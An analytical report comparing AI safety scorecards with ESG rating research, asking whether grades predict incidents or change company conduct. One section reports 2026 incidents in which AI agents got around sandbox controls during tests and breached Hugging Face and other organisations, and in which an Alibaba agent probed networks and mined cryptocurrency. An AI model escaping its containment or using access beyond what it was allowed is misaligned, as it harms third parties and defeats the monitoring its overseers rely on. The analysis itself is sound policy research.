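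Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could substantially improve safety, but they acknowledge that this assumes a framework's quality correlates with lower risk. They don't test that assumption, and nobody else seems to have tested it directly.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises concerns older commitments they made to the White House. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing their models and protecting them from theft, and nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

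OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0 and Google with 76.7. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3. The average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there. (The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment and its main text 22.9. Only 17 percent fits the company scores that the text describes.)

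A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document showing that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. They note that a company may have security reasons for not describing its defences. The scoring can also be generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking audio and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The study therefore measures how well companies document their compliance, which reflects their conduct more closely than their promises do, but still not very closely.

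Even with a shared set of indicators, the scoring left room for disagreement. Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator independently and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. With only two possible answers, people agree fairly often by chance. If both scorers said yes about 53 percent of the time, chance alone would make them disagree in 2 × 0.53 × 0.47, or about 50 percent, of cases:

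alpha ≈ 1 − 0.244 / 0.498 ≈ 0.51

That is close to the 0.55 that Berg and colleagues found among six ESG raters, who didn't share a method. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. They settled the disputed cases by discussion.

Eight companies have scores from both this study and SaferAI. The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.86, which is unlikely to be chance even with eight companies. Companies that promise more in their frameworks also tend to publish more evidence that they kept their earlier promises, which is mildly encouraging for SaferAI's ratings. But both scores depend on what a company publishes, so a company with a large policy staff would do well on both even if its engineers ignored what that staff wrote.

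The clearest case of a broken commitment is xAI's release of Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, although its framework included a promise to share such results. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks, and the final version left the thresholds out. xAI could argue that the promise was still a draft when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, because the final framework came out in August. It published a model card for Grok 4.1 that November. SaferAI rates only the framework, so xAI's score of 16 percent would have been the same if it had kept the promise.

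The AI Safety Index grades whistleblowing policies and whistleblowing records separately, which allows a small test of whether the two match. The reviewers found a mismatch at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. At DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, they found neither a published policy nor any reported retaliation, and they disagreed about how to interpret that.

### Whether high scorers do better in tests

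Benchmarks offer another check, since every company's model answers the same questions. The Future of Life Institute reports results from four collections of benchmarks for eight of the nine companies it scores; it had none for Meta's latest model. The table shows how closely each collection's ranking matches the ranking by overall score, first for all eight companies and then without Mistral, which comes last in every column.

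| Benchmark collection | Rank correlation, 8 companies | Without Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (refusing harmful requests, avoiding bias) | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| AIR-Bench (refusing requests that laws or company policies forbid) | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| TrustLLM (truthfulness, privacy, fairness and other qualities) | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (honesty, resistance to misuse and other qualities) | 0.79 | 0.68 |

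Companies with higher scores tend to have better-behaved models in these tests, but the relationship is loose and depends a good deal on one company. Two large exceptions are Alibaba, which has the best result on HELM Safety, and Z.ai, which has the best on AIR-Bench. Both have an overall grade of D-. The index includes these benchmarks, which must raise the correlations slightly, though at equal weights each collection makes up only about 2 percent of the score.

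One test in the Center for AI Safety's dashboard covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by using software and the internet. It measures how often people can trick an agent into breaking its rules. The seven companies with a result rank almost exactly the same on this test as they do by overall score, with a correlation of 0.96. OpenAI and Anthropic have failure scores in the low 40s, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are at 90 or above. Similarly, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), which covers a separate comparison, reports that leading models differ widely in how they behave as agents and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, do worst. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all release their best models as open weights, and all three score low in the index.

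The AI Safety Index does fairly well at identifying the companies with safer agents, judging by tests, but events in the following months seemed to contradict the index.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The index covers evidence up to 3 June. Between July and September, companies disclosed incidents involving agents from its four highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

OpenAI's incident has an unusually full public record. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests in July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had said earlier that the models acted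 "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's monitoring did poorly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on 21 July.

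Anthropic's disclosure followed at the end of July. According to the Anadolu Agency, its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April.

At face value, this looks bad for the index. Four companies picked at random from the nine would be exactly the top four only once in 126 times, so there is probably a real link between high scores and disclosed agent incidents, which needs explaining.

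Part of the answer is timing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, so, like Anthropic's earliest cases, it was already under way when the reviewers received their evidence. A test of whether scores predict later harm should exclude events that began before the scores existed. But the behaviour does count against the index as a description of conditions at the time, because the reviewers graded OpenAI without knowing about a serious problem inside it.

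Exposure, or how much opportunity a company has to cause harm, explains more. An agent has to be very capable to break into another company, and the top four companies have some of the most capable agents. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies. Testing also adds to exposure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both caused their breaches during safety tests, so a company that never ran such tests could not have had these incidents, however dangerous its models were.

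OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment was the highest of the nine companies' grades, partly because it tests broadly. The grade did not indicate what would later go wrong, though the written comments were slightly more useful. The institute had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using models broadly inside the company, and had warned that outside testers largely missed this period. This was one of four recommendations to OpenAI, and any four sensible recommendations have a fair chance of including one that later looks wise. Still, someone who read the report instead of the grade would have known where outsiders had the least visibility.

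### How unequal detection can reverse a ranking

The remaining explanation is that some companies notice and report more of what goes wrong. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on four things:

disclosed incidents = agent tasks × incidents per task × share detected × share of those disclosed

Suppose that a careful and a careless company both run agents for a year.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
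|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 1 | 5 |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Share of detected incidents disclosed | 75% | 50% |
| Disclosed incidents | 6 | 2 |
| Disclosed incidents per million tasks | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The careful company has half as many incidents as the careless one but discloses three times as many. The careless company's agents cause five times as many incidents per task, but the public hears about only 10 percent of them, compared with 60 percent of the careful company's. The careful company still looks worse when disclosed incidents are divided by the number of tasks, because the sixfold difference in reporting is larger than the fivefold difference in safety.

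The rated companies differ in how they detect and disclose problems. Alibaba disclosed in a research paper that one of its agents had probed internal networks and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected this before the researchers training the agent did. The reviewers gave Alibaba some credit for how it handled the incident. Outside security researchers found DeepSeek's open database, and they had to guess employees' addresses to report it because DeepSeek listed no security contact. DeepSeek never replied, although someone closed the database within about half an hour.

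Open-weight models widen the gap, because developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral can't see what downloaded copies of their models do. The person running a copy may not report an incident or may not know which model caused it. In either case, the developer's record stays clean regardless of how its models behave.

However, a company could use this argument to explain away any bad news. OpenAI's detection can't have been very good if the victim acted before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Its disclosure was also limited. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The 91-page analysis therefore doesn't cover May, when the behaviour began. The 2026 incidents show that companies with high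 scores can still have serious failures, but not whether companies with low scores have fewer failures or just fewer known ones.

### What data a real test would need

Testing whether safety scores track incidents would first require an agreed way to count incidents. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or as 700. Counting the organisations harmed would be simpler and would make Anthropic's three breaches comparable with OpenAI's. To compare rates, researchers would also need to know how many tasks each company's agents carry out, and with what access.

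Detection is harder to adjust for, but there are ways to estimate it. An outside tester could stage harmless imitation incidents inside a company and record how many its monitoring catches. Researchers could also compare two lists of real incidents, one from the company's internal records and one from victims and outside investigators. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

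estimated incidents = (number on company's list × number on outsiders' list) / number on both

In the invented example, the careful company detects 8 incidents. If outsiders find 5 incidents and 4 of them are on the company's list, the estimate is 8 × 5 / 4 = 10. The careless company detects 4. If outsiders also find 5 and only 1 of them is on the company's list, the estimate is 4 × 5 / 1 = 20. Both estimates match the true totals. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. In practice, both would tend to include the most dramatic incidents, so the estimates would be too low.

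The company's list has to include incidents it did not make public, so someone independent needs access to its internal records. That may become possible. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told developers of the most advanced AI to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors who saw these records could publish detection rates without describing any incident in detail, which would meet most of the companies' security concerns.

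With such data, researchers could repeat for AI what Chatterji and colleagues did for KLD:

later incidents = effect of score + earlier incidents + exposure

Researchers testing whether the scores predict incidents would have to use the scores as published, before reviewers learned about the later incidents, and date each incident by when it began. They should also leave the index's own incident indicator out of the score, because otherwise a company's past record could account for all of the score's predictive power, which would be wrongly attributed to the other 36 indicators. Testing the six domains separately would be even more informative, because it would show, for example, whether a company's grade for risk assessment predicts its future incidents better than its grade for information sharing does.

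The small number of companies would remain a problem for years. Shared tests of agents, such as the ones in Whitehead's tracker, could help sooner because they don't depend on a company's size, monitoring or honesty. A tracker that ran the same tests on every major release would produce dozens of results a year. These results would still come from tests rather than real use, but researchers could check how well they predict real incidents, as they did when they compared KLD's ratings with emissions records.

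## Whether companies change their conduct when they are rated

Even a score that predicts harm poorly could reduce harm if companies dislike low scores enough to behave better. Researchers have been able to test this fairly well for ESG ratings, because raters sometimes start covering a company, or change its rating, for reasons largely unrelated to its recent conduct. AI developers have made only a few changes in conduct that can be studied, and most have more than one plausible cause.

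### Better conduct or better paperwork

A low rating can lead investors to sell a company's shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Customers may go elsewhere, job candidates may turn the company down, and officials may watch it more closely. Its managers may also find the rating embarrassing.

All of this gives a company a reason to raise its grade, but not necessarily to do less harm. Improving the documents is often cheaper. The median safety framework scores 18 percent with SaferAI, and Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best practice its rivals had written down for each criterion. Because SaferAI rates only the text, a company with the median score could triple it without changing how it tests its models. The new promises might still cost it money later, since California can fine a developer that breaks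 its own framework.

### Companies that KLD began to rate

Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, who had helped to test KLD's ratings against pollution records, also studied how the ratings affected the companies. In *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), they expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. An earlier version, *Shamed and Able* (2007, revised 2008), describes the test in detail.

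KLD at first rated mainly the largest American companies. In 2001 it added the members of a broader stock market index, and in 2003 those of a broader one still. The new companies had done nothing to bring this on and couldn't refuse. Chatterji and Toffel followed 653 companies from 1999 to 2004 and compared the newly rated ones with companies that KLD never rated in that period:

effect of rating = change in rated companies' emissions − change in unrated companies' emissions

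The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a new law or a cheaper filter.

Chatterji and Toffel call a first rating poor if KLD recorded environmental concerns and no strengths. Relative to unrated companies, those with a poor first rating later reduced their toxic emissions by about 47 percent (0.64 log points) and their rate of environmental penalties by about 43 percent. Companies with a mixed or good first rating improved less.

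The companies that responded to poor ratings were those that could improve cheaply. Among companies that had emitted more for their revenue than their industry's median, a poor rating preceded a relative cut of 0.74 log points. Among the cleaner half, poorly rated companies showed no detectable improvement over unrated ones. Chatterji and Toffel argue that a dirty company can often buy standard equipment or copy its competitors, while a clean one needs expensive new technology to improve.

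This is the best evidence that a rating can change what a company does, because a nicer sustainability report doesn't lower the pounds of chemicals or the number of fines. But it isn't a clean experiment, because poor ratings depended on the companies' own records, and index membership determined only when KLD started rating them. KLD's concerns included recent fines, and a company that has had an unusually bad year will often return to normal whatever its rating. Comparing these companies with equally dirty unrated ones reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

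The size of the effect is also uncertain. Chatterji and Toffel added 1 to every emissions figure before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. A company that goes from 1,000 pounds to none then shows a fall of 6.9 log points, so a few small emitters that stopped emitting could account for much of the average. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the 47 percent cut it seems to imply.

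Chatterji and Toffel's comparison of rated and unrated companies may understate the effect of ratings. In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (2015), Sharkey and Bromley found that companies rated by KLD cut their toxic emissions more when KLD also rated their peers, and that some unrated companies cut theirs too. The unrated companies in Chatterji and Toffel's study may also have responded a little to the ratings.

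### What follows an MSCI upgrade or downgrade

In *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023), Berg, Heeb and Kölbel studied more recent ratings. They collected 4,679 changes in MSCI's letter ratings of 3,665 American companies between 2013 and 2020, and followed the companies for up to two years after each change.

| Outcome | After a downgrade | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company held by ESG funds | 13.1% lower after two years | 17.1% higher after two years |
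| Return on its shares, relative to what one would expect | 3.78% lower at the lowest point, after 19 months | 2.62% higher at the highest point, after 22 months |
| Capital spending | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Environmental practices | No detectable change | Almost no change |
| Social practices | Somewhat worse | No detectable change |
| Governance practices | Better | Worse |

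ESG funds clearly act on ratings. They mostly follow the same rater, since changes in four other raters' scores had no detectable effect on their holdings. Disagreement between raters therefore doesn't seem to cancel out the pressure on companies, at least in the United States.

These funds put little pressure on companies, though. In September 2020 they owned less than 0.2 percent of the total assets in the sample. If ESG funds held 0.2 percent of a company, a 13.1 percent drop in their holdings would amount to about 0.026 percent of its shares. Such a small sale seems unlikely to lower returns by 2.37 percent within a year, the study's estimate for downgrades. Other investors may also respond to the ratings, or something else may have happened to the companies at the same time. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel allow for both possibilities, although their results held up when they took major media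 scandals into account.

The study measured practices using the part of MSCI's data that scores how well a company manages each issue, leaving out how exposed it is. Governance was the only area in which companies improved after a downgrade. Their governance also worsened after an upgrade. This pattern could arise because managers care about the letter rating and relax once they have it, or because scores that have just moved a long way tend to drift back. The environmental and social scores didn't drift back, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

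Berg, Heeb and Kölbel speculate that governance reform is cheaper and less controversial than environmental or social reform. A board can appoint an independent chair at one meeting, while replacing a refinery takes much longer. MSCI also relies partly on what companies disclose, so some of the improvement may be in disclosure rather than conduct.

They contrast their results with those of Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, who found that companies in an international sample improved their environmental and social practices after bad press. The samples and methods differ, but managers may find news of a particular scandal harder to tolerate than a rating downgrade from A to BBB.

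### When expensive capital makes a dirty company dirtier

Even if ratings did move a lot of money, the result might not be what ESG investors want. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, examine what happens to emissions when capital becomes cheaper for clean ("green") companies and more expensive for dirty ("brown") ones. They define:

impact elasticity = change in environmental impact / change in cost of capital

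A draft from October 2024 sorts companies into fifths by emissions relative to revenue, using data for 2002 to 2020. The dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the cleanest. The insurer Travelers, for example, emitted about 1 tonne of carbon per $1 million of revenue in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which supplies heavy building materials, emitted about 1,000. If Travelers cut its emissions to zero, the reduction per dollar of revenue would be about the same as if Martin Marietta cut its emissions by 0.1 percent.

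Hartzmark and Shue then look at events that make it easier or harder for a company to raise money. After a year in which a brown company's shares returned 10 percent, it emitted about 8 tonnes less per $1 million of revenue. That reduction is larger than the average green company's total emissions per $1 million of revenue. Brown companies emitted more after bad years, while green companies hardly changed after good or bad years. The results were similar when Hartzmark and Shue used the returns of other companies in the same industry, which a company's own emissions plans can hardly affect.

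Their explanation is that clean projects tend to cost more at the start and pay off later. They value a project with a standard formula:

value = next year's cash / (cost of capital − growth rate)

Suppose a company can keep running an old plant that earns $8 million a year, or build a cleaner one that earns $4 million next year and 4 percent more each year after that. With a cost of capital of 8 percent, each is worth $100 million. If investors raise its cost of capital to 9 percent, the old plant is worth $89 million and the cleaner one only $80 million, so the company keeps the old plant.

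This doesn't prove that ESG investing raises emissions overall. Hartzmark and Shue measure emissions per dollar of revenue, and they accept that a brown company will shrink, and emit less in total, if capital becomes expensive enough. They also assume that companies respond to pressure from ESG investors as they do to any other rise in the cost of capital. In the abstract of their December 2023 draft, they suggested that ESG investing "may be counterproductive", but in later versions they claim only that it contains a counterproductive channel.

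ESG investors could offset that channel by rewarding brown companies that improve. Hartzmark and Shue find that they mostly haven't, because funds and ESG ratings reward percentage cuts in emissions, and a green company emits so little that even a small reduction is a large percentage cut.

### Why these results are compatible

One study found that companies polluted less after a bad rating, another found that they barely changed, and a third found that dirty companies polluted more when capital was expensive. The studies looked at different companies, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Chatterji and Toffel found a response only among companies with poor first ratings and cheap ways to improve. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel averaged over thousands of companies, including many with little pollution to cut, and most of the rating changes they studied were at companies that had already been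 rated. A strong response by a few dirty companies could easily have little effect on that average. By 2013, companies had presumably also made some of the cheap improvements that were available in 2001.

The effect Hartzmark and Shue describe is probably too small to notice after a single downgrade. If a 10 percent fall in returns is associated with an extra 8 tonnes of emissions per $1 million of revenue, then the 2.37 percent that a company loses after an MSCI downgrade is associated with about 2 tonnes. The average brown company emits roughly 1,300 tonnes per $1 million of revenue, so its emissions would rise by around 0.15 percent. Embarrassment may well push a brown company to cut emissions while a higher cost of capital pushes it to raise them, but a small cut would be enough to offset a rise of this size.

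The most consistent finding across the studies is that companies that responded to a rating mostly made changes that were cheap for them, such as fixing a leaky plant or reorganising a board.

### Surveys, frameworks and Meta's rise

A company's decision to answer an AI scorecard's survey is the response easiest to trace to the scorecard, since the survey would not exist without it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), an announcement for the Future of Life Institute, reports that five of eight companies took part, which the institute presented as a first. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, claims in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that there was little or no interest at the beginning and that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions".

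Tegmark is well placed to hear about such discussions, but he also has an interest in the survey's success. The number of companies answering it was still five in July 2026, by then out of nine. xAI had dropped out, and Meta seems to have taken its place. Answering the survey shows that someone at the company cares about the grade, but it takes little effort and doesn't make any model safer.

Published safety frameworks would be a more substantial response. Twelve companies have released one since the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where developers promised governments they would. The institute's first index came out six months after the summit, so it can't be the reason for the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by then.

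Laws explain the later updates at least as well as grades do. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The EU's code of practice requires developers to give their frameworks to the AI Office, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators in Illinois have taken up the subject.

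xAI and Z.ai make a useful comparison. xAI ignored the latest survey and got a failing grade, but it has a published framework. Z.ai answered the survey and has none. If the wish for a better grade were what made companies publish frameworks, one would expect the reverse. All five companies with updated frameworks are American, and the four in the index without one are Chinese or French. Two companies can't settle the matter, but the pattern fits legal and political pressure at home better than it fits the scorecard.

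Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place is the best candidate for an improvement in response to a low grade. The institute's reviewers credit Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks and with paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The payments are a practice rather than a disclosure. But xAI's fall from fourth to seventh would have lifted Meta by one place even if Meta had done nothing, and the new framework also helps Meta comply with California's law. Meta also gave the reviewers more evidence by answering the survey, so part of the rise may reflect things it was already doing.

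### The weakened pause pledges

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the best grades, have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" and think it has undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, says companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

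Anthropic made the clearest change. The third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. It said the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It replaced the old promise with public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

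The reviewers accept some of this. They credit Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, but their recommendations to the company begin with reversing the change and restoring the credibility of its commitments. Whether or not Anthropic is right about the effects of pausing alone, its grades don't seem to have mattered enough to prevent the change. The company had received grades for its framework in several editions of the index and could expect criticism.

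Anthropic had little to lose in the ratings by weakening its pledges. Dropping a full letter grade on safety frameworks lowers a company's overall score by only about 0.17 points, and in July Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38. Its three closest rivals had also weakened their pledges, so a lower grade for doing so was unlikely to change the order. Stelling and colleagues warn of a similar problem in the frameworks themselves. Several companies define acceptable risk by comparison with competitors, so they can all lower their standards together.

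The obvious cause of the four companies' retreat is competition, which Anthropic and some of the others cite themselves, and the scorecards weren't strong enough to offset it. The retreat doesn't show that high grades make companies less careful, since Mistral and DeepSeek had no published framework in which to weaken a pledge, and the four might have retreated sooner or further if no one had graded them.

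### The rise and fall of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest series of scores, and it provides both the best evidence that AI developers respond to a rater and some of the most discouraging evidence. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the Stanford researchers asked developers to submit reports, and each developer disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. Most of that information would probably have stayed private without the index.

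By December 2025 the average had fallen 17 points, to about 41. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell about 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The other 11 points or so came from changes in which companies the index covered. Several open developers with high scores had left, and xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba had entered with low ones.

Even those 6 points partly reflect a change in the scoring rather than a loss of transparency. Wan and colleagues had revised the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have scored lower. But stricter questions can't easily explain why the nine companies' scores moved in different directions. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

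The 2024 edition covered only developers that had agreed to submit a report. In 2025, Wan and colleagues also scored companies that hadn't agreed, including Anthropic, which had submitted one the year before. Some companies evidently lost interest in cooperating once the novelty wore off. IBM's score shows that a company can still do very well if it wants to, and IBM's business customers may ask for this kind of information before they buy.

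### Pressure without invested money

Funds buy and sell shares according to MSCI's ratings. For a company worth $50 billion, a loss of 2.37 percent comes to about $1.2 billion, which a board will notice even if it doesn't know the cause. No comparable group of funds trades on the AI Safety Index or SaferAI's ratings. Several of the rated developers are private, and AI models are only part of what investors in Google or Alibaba are buying.

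A lack of investor money is less of a handicap for AI safety scores than it seems, because KLD didn't have much behind it either when companies responded to its ratings. *Shamed and Able* puts the funds that relied on KLD at a little over $10 billion. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006, the pension investor TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's shares, about 0.05 percent of its value of around $100 billion at the time. If poorly rated companies did cut their emissions because of KLD, embarrassment or fear of regulators is a likelier reason than the cost of capital.

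AI developers may be more sensitive than most companies to what their staff think, because they compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety and could leave over it. A scorecard could also change companies' conduct through legislation. If legislators conclude from it that voluntary frameworks are too vague, they can make rules for every developer, including those that ignore the scorecard.

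The ESG studies also suggest that companies respond to grades when the changes are inexpensive. Publishing a whistleblowing policy, appointing an executive in charge of risk and paying for reports of flaws all cost little for a company of this size. Delaying a model while rivals release theirs could cost billions. The Future of Life Institute says companies can carry out its recommendations with "relatively modest effort", but these include restoring the pause pledges at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the most expensive item on the list. Developers' behavior so far fits this pattern, as they have answered surveys and improved documents while retreating on pauses.

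### How to isolate a scorecard's effect

Repeating Chatterji and Toffel's test would require a scorecard to start covering many developers at once for reasons unrelated to their conduct. With nine companies in the AI Safety Index, chosen mainly for their capable models, this isn't possible. Comparing topics within the same companies is more promising:

effect of scorecard = change on graded topics − change on similar ungraded topics

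The transparency index covers energy use, for example, but the AI Safety Index doesn't. If the AI Safety Index itself affects what companies do, they should improve more on the topics it grades than on topics like energy use. The comparison should leave out any topic that a new law covers, or at least include developers the law doesn't apply to.

The institute could also run a small experiment to test whether publishing its recommendations changes what companies do. Its staff could write eight recommendations for each of the nine companies, publish a random half, and hold back the rest until the next edition, giving 36 published and 36 unpublished. If companies adopted 40 percent of the published recommendations and 10 percent of the others, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but 20 and 10 percent would be inconclusive. These estimates assume that the 72 decisions are independent,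 which they would not quite be, and someone would have to check that companies had changed their practices and not just announced a change. The institute already publishes only three or four recommendations for most companies, so it could run the experiment without publishing fewer than it does now.

Internal company records could settle individual cases. An auditor or former employee might be able to show when Meta decided to extend its bug bounty program and whether anyone mentioned the index at the time. If staff were drafting the change before they saw a low grade, the grade can hardly have been the reason for it.

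## Whether a practice score can stand in for a company's net effect

Suppose a scorecard correctly ranked developers by how dangerous their own models are and pushed all of them to improve. A developer with the top grade could still leave the world in more danger than if it had never existed, because its success might make careless rivals rush. It could also do far more good than its grade reflects if those rivals copied its safeguards.

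### The parts of a net effect

A company's net effect on risk is:

net effect = risk in the world with the company − risk in the world without it

A positive figure means that the company adds risk. For an AI developer, the figure has at least four parts.

- **Harm from its own systems.** Someone may misuse the developer's models, or the models may do damage without anyone intending it.
- **Effects on rivals.** A strong new model can make other developers cut their testing short to keep up. A good safeguard can become something customers expect from everyone.
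- **Research that others use.** Other developers can adopt a published method for detecting deception in models. They can also adopt a method that makes models more capable.
- **Influence on law.** A developer can help to pass a safety law, weaken it or kill it.

An invented example shows how much the other parts can matter. Suppose all the other developers in the world have, between them, a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. Consider adding one of two companies to that world. The first is careful and has one of the best models on the market. The second is careless, but its models are so far behind that rivals ignore it. The table shows how many percentage points each part adds to the chance of a catastrophe. (Adding the parts up is a simplification, since more than one company could cause a catastrophe.)

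| Part | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Own systems | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Rivals' speed | +3.0 | 0 |
| Rivals' standards | −0.5 | 0 |
| Research others use | −0.5 | 0 |
| Influence on law | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Net effect** | **+2.5** | **+2.0** |

The careful developer's own systems are half as dangerous, its research helps others, and it supports good laws. Even so, it raises the total risk to 12.5 percent, compared with 12 percent for the careless developer.

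If the other developers are already going as fast as their chips and staff allow, the careful developer might add 1 point through its effect on their speed instead of 3. With everything else unchanged, its net effect would fall to +0.5, a quarter of the careless developer's. If it didn't speed up its rivals at all, its net effect would be −0.5, and the world would be safer with it than without it.

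The careful developer has the same documents, tests and safeguards in all three cases, so it would also get the same practice score.

Three of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators clearly concern effects beyond a developer's own systems: technical safety research, support for outside research, and engagement with regulation. If reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally, these three would make up 10 percent of the overall score. No indicator covers a developer's effect on its rivals' speed, which decides the result in the example.

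### Tesla, ExxonMobil and the S&P 500 ESG Index

ESG raters faced a milder form of this problem. In May 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices announced that it had removed the electric carmaker Tesla from the S&P 500 ESG Index, a version of the S&P 500 for investors who care about sustainability. ExxonMobil stayed in the index. *Musk claims S&P ‘lost their integrity’ after Tesla gets booted from sustainability* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded by calling ESG "a scam".

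Dorn (2022), S&P's head of ESG indexes for North America, explains why Tesla was removed from the S&P 500 ESG Index in *标普 500 ESG指数的年度调整*, the Chinese version of her post on the changes. Tesla's score had hardly changed, but other carmakers' scores had risen, which left it in the bottom quarter of its industry group worldwide. It had lost marks on its low-carbon strategy and its code of business conduct. S&P also counted two controversies against it: claims of racial discrimination and poor working conditions at its factory in Fremont, California, and its handling of a federal investigation into deaths and injuries linked to its Autopilot driving system.

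Hetzner notes that S&P didn't explain why it had chosen ExxonMobil over Tesla, but under S&P's rules the two companies never compete for the same place. According to *The S&P 500 ESG Index* (Dorn, Sánchez and Rowton, 2022), S&P excludes companies in certain businesses, including thermal coal, tobacco and oil sands, and companies with scores in the bottom quarter of their industry group. It then adds the highest-scoring remaining companies in each group until they make up about 75 percent of the group's market value. Ordinary oil production isn't an excluded business, so some oil companies are almost certain to get in. ExxonMobil was the index's ninth-largest holding, while Chevron lost its place because of a low score.

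The result looks backwards to someone interested in net effect, since Tesla sells cars that can replace petrol cars, while ExxonMobil sells petrol. Dorn accepts that Tesla may be helping to take petrol cars off the road, but says it has fallen behind its peers on ESG more broadly.

Tesla's earlier and later scores suggest that paperwork also affected its rating. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Tesla Not an Automatic Addition to the S&P 500 ESG Index* (2020) reports that Tesla scored a nearly perfect 99 for low-carbon strategy, but that low marks for environmental reporting and for its environmental policies and management systems brought down its environmental score. Tesla returned to the index in 2023 after disclosing more environmental information, in the same revision that dropped ExxonMobil and restored Chevron. Kerber's *Tesla returns to S&P 500 ESG index with more environmental disclosures*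 (2023) quotes S&P as saying that Tesla had done better "especially on environmental factors". S&P mentioned new information on how Tesla assesses physical climate risks and manages its supply chain, neither of which changes what a Tesla emits on the road.

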